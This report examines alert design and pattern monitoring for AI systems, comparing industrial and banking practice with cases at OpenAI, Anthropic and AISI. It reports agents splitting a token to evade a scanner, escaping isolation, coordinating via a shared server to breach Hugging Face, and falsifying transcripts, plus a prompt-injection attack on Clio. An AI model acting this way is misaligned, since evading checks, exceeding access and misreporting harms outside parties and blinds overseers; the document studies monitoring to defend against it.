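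These numbers are sensible conventions, not fixed limits on human attention. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that plants generally accept them, but that the Center for Operator Performance, an industry consortium, wasn't sure they were right and commissioned an experiment.

If the assistant's bank sent an alert for each of its 1,009 daily flags, that would be about seven every ten minutes. At five minutes per alert, one reviewer working without a break could handle two in that time. The recommended rate of one alert every ten minutes would take half her time and leave the rest for harder cases. The bank should count alerts per person on duty, because ten alert rules from five teams may each look harmless but all reach the same engineer.

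The rule about action is even more useful. Before the bank adds an alert, the alert's owner should write down what the recipient will do. For example, if payments appear in the ledger but not in the audit trail, the recipient pauses refunds. If nobody would act on the assistant's replies becoming 10% longer, the bank should put that figure on a chart instead of adding an alert. The bank can still measure everything, as airlines do, because a measurement without an alert interrupts nobody.

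Sometimes the only honest instruction to give with an alert is "investigate", even though it is weak guidance. Engineers in a plant usually know in advance why a tank might overfill and which valve to close, but a rise in flagged refunds can have causes that nobody has seen before. The bank can at least specify the first step and the level of flagged refunds at which the recipient should switch off the refund tool.

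Some targets don't transfer from one industry to another. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* suggests that the ten most frequent alarms should produce at most about 5% of the total, and that a plant should act if they produce more than 20%. These limits make sense for a plant with thousands of possible alarms. A bank with 15 alert rules will always exceed both, though it should still look at which rules produce the most alerts.

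Reducing alarms can also make operators less aware of what the plant is doing. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean removing nine alarms out of ten, and companies struggle to do this while maintaining that awareness. The bank's engineers could similarly lose track of what the assistant is doing if they see only its alerts.

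### Do these methods fit AI?

All four industries know fairly well what they are looking for. Structuring has a legal definition, and an aircraft type has approved limits that stay the same for years. An AI model's behaviour can change with each release, and a new model may fail in a way that none of the bank's categories describes. The bank can reduce this problem by defining categories by the harm caused, such as money paid to the wrong person, instead of by the model's behaviour. Those categories still apply when the model changes, though they won't reveal a new kind of harm.

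Baselines are harder to replace. The FAA's guidance allows three to six months between an airline's first recorded data and the official start of its programme, partly because it takes time to adjust the limits and confirm that the readings are right. By then the bank may have replaced its model. The problem is worse for rare harms. A new version that receives a tenth of the traffic makes 10,000 decisions a day, so a flag that occurs once in 100,000 decisions would take a month to reach the three cases that Evans and colleagues require.

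But drug regulators have no past data on a new drug either, so they compare it with other drugs in the same database. The bank can likewise compare the new version with the old one by keeping the old one on part of its traffic during the test, as long as the provider still offers the old version and the new one doesn't fix a serious fault.

These practices don't all depend on the law forcing companies to report. Suspicious cash reporting does, and drug makers' reporting largely does, but FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a 2026 filing, still describes the flight data programme as voluntary. The main thing the bank lacks is a shared database. If the same model makes the same rare mistake once at each of 50 companies, none of them has three cases, but a regulator who could see all 50 would have noticed long ago.

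The most serious objection to monitoring patterns comes from efforts to detect money laundering, where companies have spent heavily with disputed results. At the 11 banks GAO studied, each suspicious activity report cost between about $300 and $18,000. On average, monitoring and investigating alerts accounted for 83% of the cost, while completing and filing the reports accounted for about 7%. A senior Treasury official has called the time and money spent reporting legitimate businesses for suspected structuring inefficient and unnecessary, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*. Sources told BuzzFeed News that nobody reads most suspicious activity reports.

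Investigators take a different view. In GAO's survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, more than 72% of staff said they had used reports filed under the US anti-money-laundering law in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. Law enforcement agencies also worried about a proposal to double the dollar thresholds for filing, which would have cut suspicious activity reports by 21% and cash reports by 65%.

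Both sides can be right. An investigator who has a suspect searches the database for his name, as agencies did for about 133,000 cases in 2018, and may find a report that nobody had opened since the bank filed it. That report is valuable as a record even though it was useless as an alert. Still, if privacy law and the banks allowed it, storing and searching the transactions themselves would have been cheaper than having staff investigate 7,000 alerts for nine reports.

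Banks also rarely learn which of their reports helped. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that the Treasury and some agencies measured outcomes such as how many reports led to investigations, but didn't consistently pass the results on. Without this information, a bank has little basis for dropping a useless scenario. The assistant's bank, however, investigates its own alerts, so it can retire a rule that has interrupted people for six months without changing anything, unless the rule guards against something rare and severe.

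## What have AI developers learned from watching sequences and whole populations?

AI developers look for patterns mainly by following one agent or user through a whole sequence of actions, or by grouping the activity of many users and examining what each group has in common. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts, which give few error rates. The evidence includes cases in which one alert was enough, and one in which staff investigated a correct alert and let the activity continue.

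### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff an internal model that could work on a problem on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why approving the model's actions one at a time didn't work. The usual controls block a forbidden action and ask the user about a sensitive one, but this model often kept looking for another route after a control stopped it.

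In one case, a model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it because its code contained a login token. The model then split the token into pieces so that the scanner would not detect it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but nobody would have approved the result. The model stated that it was trying to get past the scanner, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. Someone reading the whole trajectory would therefore easily have noticed the evasion, especially if the record included the blocked attempt as well as the allowed steps that followed.

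In another case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and posted the results on the website. Earlier models had given up at that point.

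OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. One weakness is that users, who want the task finished, may dismiss these alerts, as many doctors do with drug warnings.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a "small set" of cases in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before and missed only low-severity ones. It doesn't give the number of cases, the share caught or the rate of false alarms. Even an exact count would have been hard to interpret, because the model didn't always misbehave in the same way when OpenAI repeated a case.

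The "low severity" label is also debatable. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. It did no damage because it timed out, but an investigator who judged it by what the model attempted might have rated it more severe.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. But it had also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, so the monitor may not be the only reason.

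### The signals before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day its security staff found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent from the internet and the other agents. But the agents all downloaded software from the same internal server, which ran a program called Artifactory, and they used that server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

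In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI describes the signals it had before and after the intrusion, which took place from 11 to 13 July:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who had it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents had forbidden internet access | An internal team | Incident leaders still didn't know about the board on 5 July |
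| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network | On-call responders | They traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the Artifactory server | Incident responders | They found that someone had gained administrator access, and rebuilt the server; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | Hugging Face | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
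| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts | OpenAI's security staff | They began to stop the test that day |
| 20 July | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files | Both companies | Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which helped to connect the two investigations |

Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen the message board about six weeks before the intrusion, and the responders on 27 June had found it again. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the failure on 5 July didn't know the board existed or understand why it mattered that agents were writing to one another. Their repairs closed some of the agents' routes and happened to wipe the board, but by 8 July the agents had internet access and a new board.

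OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. They may have thought the alert was harmless because scanning a network looks normal when a model is taking a hacking test. The signals also looked like different kinds of problem: odd behaviour by a model, a network scan, a broken server and strange use of accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that staff may need expertise from several teams to recognise it.

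All four of OpenAI's internal signals up to 19 July involved Artifactory. If each team had recorded its observations under the name of the affected system, a search on 5 July would have returned the two earlier signals. Grouping by test would have worked less well, because the activity in May came from other work, including training runs. However, the right grouping key is much easier to choose after an incident, and a server that thousands of agents use will produce many harmless reports.

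Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Staff did investigate the 27 June alert and found its cause, so "missed" isn't quite right for that one. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but says in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have".

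OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure about an alert. In June, the test continued unless someone decided to stop it. Now the most severe alerts from the software that monitors models' reasoning and actions page staff at any hour, and staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing rules for which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. These changes may help more than another detector would have, since the June alert was correct. They will also interrupt more research, but OpenAI gives no figures for how often staff are paged for false alarms.

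### What 1,200 agents looked like together

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages.

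A monitor that counted how many supposedly isolated agents were writing to the same place could have detected this on the first evening. The count should have been zero, so the monitor would not have needed a subtle statistical test. A monitor that checked each agent separately would have had to detect the problem from one agent's part in it.

Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so we have only OpenAI's account of the sequence of signals. Companies also have some choice over what they publish. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, while the model that did most of the damage was for internal research only.

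The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases they saw were small. OpenAI says that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool calls, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different logs or attempts. Whether falsified records reach a monitor matters because the monitor may approve a falsified trajectory. The best protection, as with any audit trail, is a second record that the agent can't reach.

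OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had helped to produce the research model. During training, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. An alert on the overall rate would therefore probably have missed the change. OpenAI would have needed a separate count of serious cases to catch it, and made that count only afterwards.

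Before the incident, OpenAI's software monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI claims that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the claim is little evidence of how quickly the software would catch a different kind of incident.

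### When one alert was enough

OpenAI's successful response began with one alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator access to a group of machines. The alert was enough to start an investigation, but the agents acted faster than the people responding to it.

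The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the UK government, had a similar incident later that month. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a hacking test. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It had run the test 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 19 in total.

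According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. Detection therefore took up to three days, even though containment took an hour. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knew of no harm. Anthropic says the model was its Claude Mythos 5 and that AISI had deliberately given it internet access. An alert on any internet use would therefore have been useless in that test, though very useful in OpenAI's.

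Both incidents support alerting on single events, with some reservations. One event can show that a transfer's destination is unusual, but it may take several to establish that its size is unusual compared with normal traffic. Both organisations also needed a full record after the alert, because they had to go back through many runs to find out what else had happened.

There is also evidence that a check on single actions could have prevented much of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. This reviewer wasn't part of the original tests, but in preliminary experiments OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

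This can be reconciled with OpenAI's other finding, that judging actions one by one isn't enough for long-running models. Using another company's leaked credentials is wrong whatever came before it, so a check can recognise it from one action, but splitting up a piece of text looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that a scanner has just blocked that text. Even in the Hugging Face case, the reviewer would have missed some actions, and a persistent agent may try again. When Anthropic replayed a comparable check on its own incidents, the results were much more mixed.

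### Summaries of everything one user does

A single action can be even harder to judge when a person has asked for it. A user who asks a model to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which makes money by faking clicks on ads. The difference becomes clear only after many requests.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns among people who let its Claude models operate a computer. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. Another step combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on the user's activity. The report rates how harmful the activity is and cites the interactions that support the rating, so that a person can check them.

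Reviewers compared a sample of the short summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the activity was harmful. These figures measure only the quality of the summaries, and a monitor can still misjudge activity that was summarised well. Sumers and colleagues found the longer reports highly reliable in practice. They also measured precision and recall against reviewers' judgements of harm, but didn't publish the results.

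Unlike an ordinary classifier, the summarising model can report harm that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic's system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically covered. Apart from activity by authorised testers, the worst misuse it found was a small amount of advertising spam. This is reassuring, but it also means there were few serious cases from real users for the monitor to find.

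### The flagged messages in the Raine case

A chatbot company may also have to notice when a user's own safety is at risk. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of negligence and product liability.

Tech Policy Press quotes figures from the lawsuit about how OpenAI's moderation system scored his conversations with ChatGPT. The parents allege that:

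- the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content;
- 181 of these scored over 50% confidence, and 23 scored over 90%;
- he mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

According to PPC Land's account of the original complaint, this happened over seven months, and no safety protocol ended the conversations or directed him to human help. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the family also alleges that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations or sent messages to human reviewers, and that it used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

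OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and hadn't caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it.

The figures on both sides could be correct. A suggestion to seek help responds to one message, but if the same user needs that suggestion a hundred times, the repetition is a reason to try something else. By the parents' figures, the system flagged nearly two messages a day on average, so a score that added up each user's flags could have shown that the danger was continuing.

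The case is still weak evidence that pattern alerts work better than single-event alerts. If the allegations are right, 23 messages scored over 90%, and an alert on any one of them could have brought in a person. The alleged failure is that no flag led to human intervention, however OpenAI counted them. It also isn't clear how many other users had similar scores, or how many of them were in danger, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many alerts reviewers would have faced.

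OpenAI acknowledged that its protections may not have worked as intended in long conversations, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. Fortune (2025) reported that the company promised an update with stronger safeguards for longer conversations, better responses to users in crisis and easier access to emergency services. OpenAI also said that GPT-5, released that month, had made progress on reducing excessive agreement and emotional reliance.

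### Grouping a million conversations

Following one user can't reveal a scheme in which each of a hundred accounts does very little. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across accounts without having staff read every conversation. For a study of ordinary use, they ran it on a million conversations with Claude:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
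2. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and puts similar ones into groups.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a summary.
5. Another check removes groups whose summaries still contain private information.

An analyst then sees the groups and their summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company that analyzed that many every day would pay roughly $18,000 a year at the same price.

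Tamkin and colleagues tested the grouping on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This test measured how well Clio sorts conversations by topic, not what share of abuse it finds. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final summaries.

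Clio has found some coordinated abuse. In one case, many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were automated and coordinated, so Anthropic removed them. Another group of accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexual role-play. Those conversations did break the rules, but Anthropic says it removed the accounts because they were coordinated. A search for repeated text would have missed several of the schemes Clio found, because the wording varied while the meaning stayed the same.

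For this kind of safety work, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's privacy protections, the removal of small groups and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff connect results to accounts. That makes sense, since Anthropic can't ban an account without identifying it, but the privacy results for Clio's public statistics don't apply to its use as a monitor. Staff review conversations before they act, because a group may include innocent users.

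Clio finds patterns shared by many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A company worried about one user building a weapon still needs to check individual conversations.

### Can somebody manipulate the groups?

In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot that let outside researchers use Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. It published summaries from the pilot and commissioned an outside privacy audit, whose testers couldn't identify any users.

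In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that this is enough. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, using artificial medical conversations. The attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and planted conversations that would be grouped with that person's and that contained instructions to the model that writes the summaries. The attacker could work out the person's illness from the published summary in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong when a summary appeared to reveal it.

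The minimum group size didn't help, because the attacker supplied the other members of the group. The model that checks summaries for private information was also unreliable. The attack worked on fewer people when there were more conversations in total. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice, but accepted that attacks of this kind were a risk. The researchers reply that outside access gives more people a reason to try it.

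If planted text can make a summarising model reveal private information, similar text might make a model used for monitoring describe a fraud as routine customer service. Sumers and colleagues don't publish the exact prompt for their summariser, partly for this reason. A company can also keep a few simple counts, such as refunds per account, that no wording in a conversation can change.

### The missing comparison

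Anthropic's closest comparison of patterns with single flags is an experiment with Clio. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They then compared the average score in each group of conversations with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two measures rose and fell together perfectly.

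The disagreements were more useful than the overall result. The classifiers flagged too many requests for help with job applications and too many questions about Dungeons & Dragons creatures, apparently because the creatures' combat statistics looked violent. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of one group of role-play conversations with sensitive themes.

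A reviewer who reads one wrongly flagged CV may think it is a random error, but a reviewer who sees a group of them can tell that the check has a problem with CVs. However, both measures in this experiment assessed conversations one at a time, and the grouping came afterwards. The researchers also treated the model's scores as correct. The experiment shows that groups help a company find mistakes in its classifiers, but not whether a pattern alert would have found more harm than the classifiers did, or found it sooner.

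These accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic don't include that comparison. Dubey's comparison of accumulating and single-step monitors comes closer, but it used research tasks instead of customers' traffic.

A fair comparison would run both kinds of alert over the same month of stored records and give each the same amount of reviewers' time. Otherwise the method that sends more alerts will tend to find more harm just because people read more. The reviewers shouldn't know which method raised a case. They should also count cases instead of alerts, because one pattern alert may cover 40 decisions. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

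| | Single-event alerts | Pattern alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of review | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful cases found | 60 | 45 |
| Cases the other method missed | 40 | 25 |
| Median delay | 1 minute | 2 days |

Here the single-event alerts find more harm, and much faster, but a company that used only those would miss 25 cases. Whether the pattern alerts are worth another 100 hours depends on what those 25 cases are. They might be spam accounts, or thefts that no check on a single decision could have caught.

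Reviewers would also need to read a sample of the records that neither method flagged. OpenAI and Anthropic already store and replay transcripts, so they could run this test on at least some of their traffic. They could publish the counts without the conversations.
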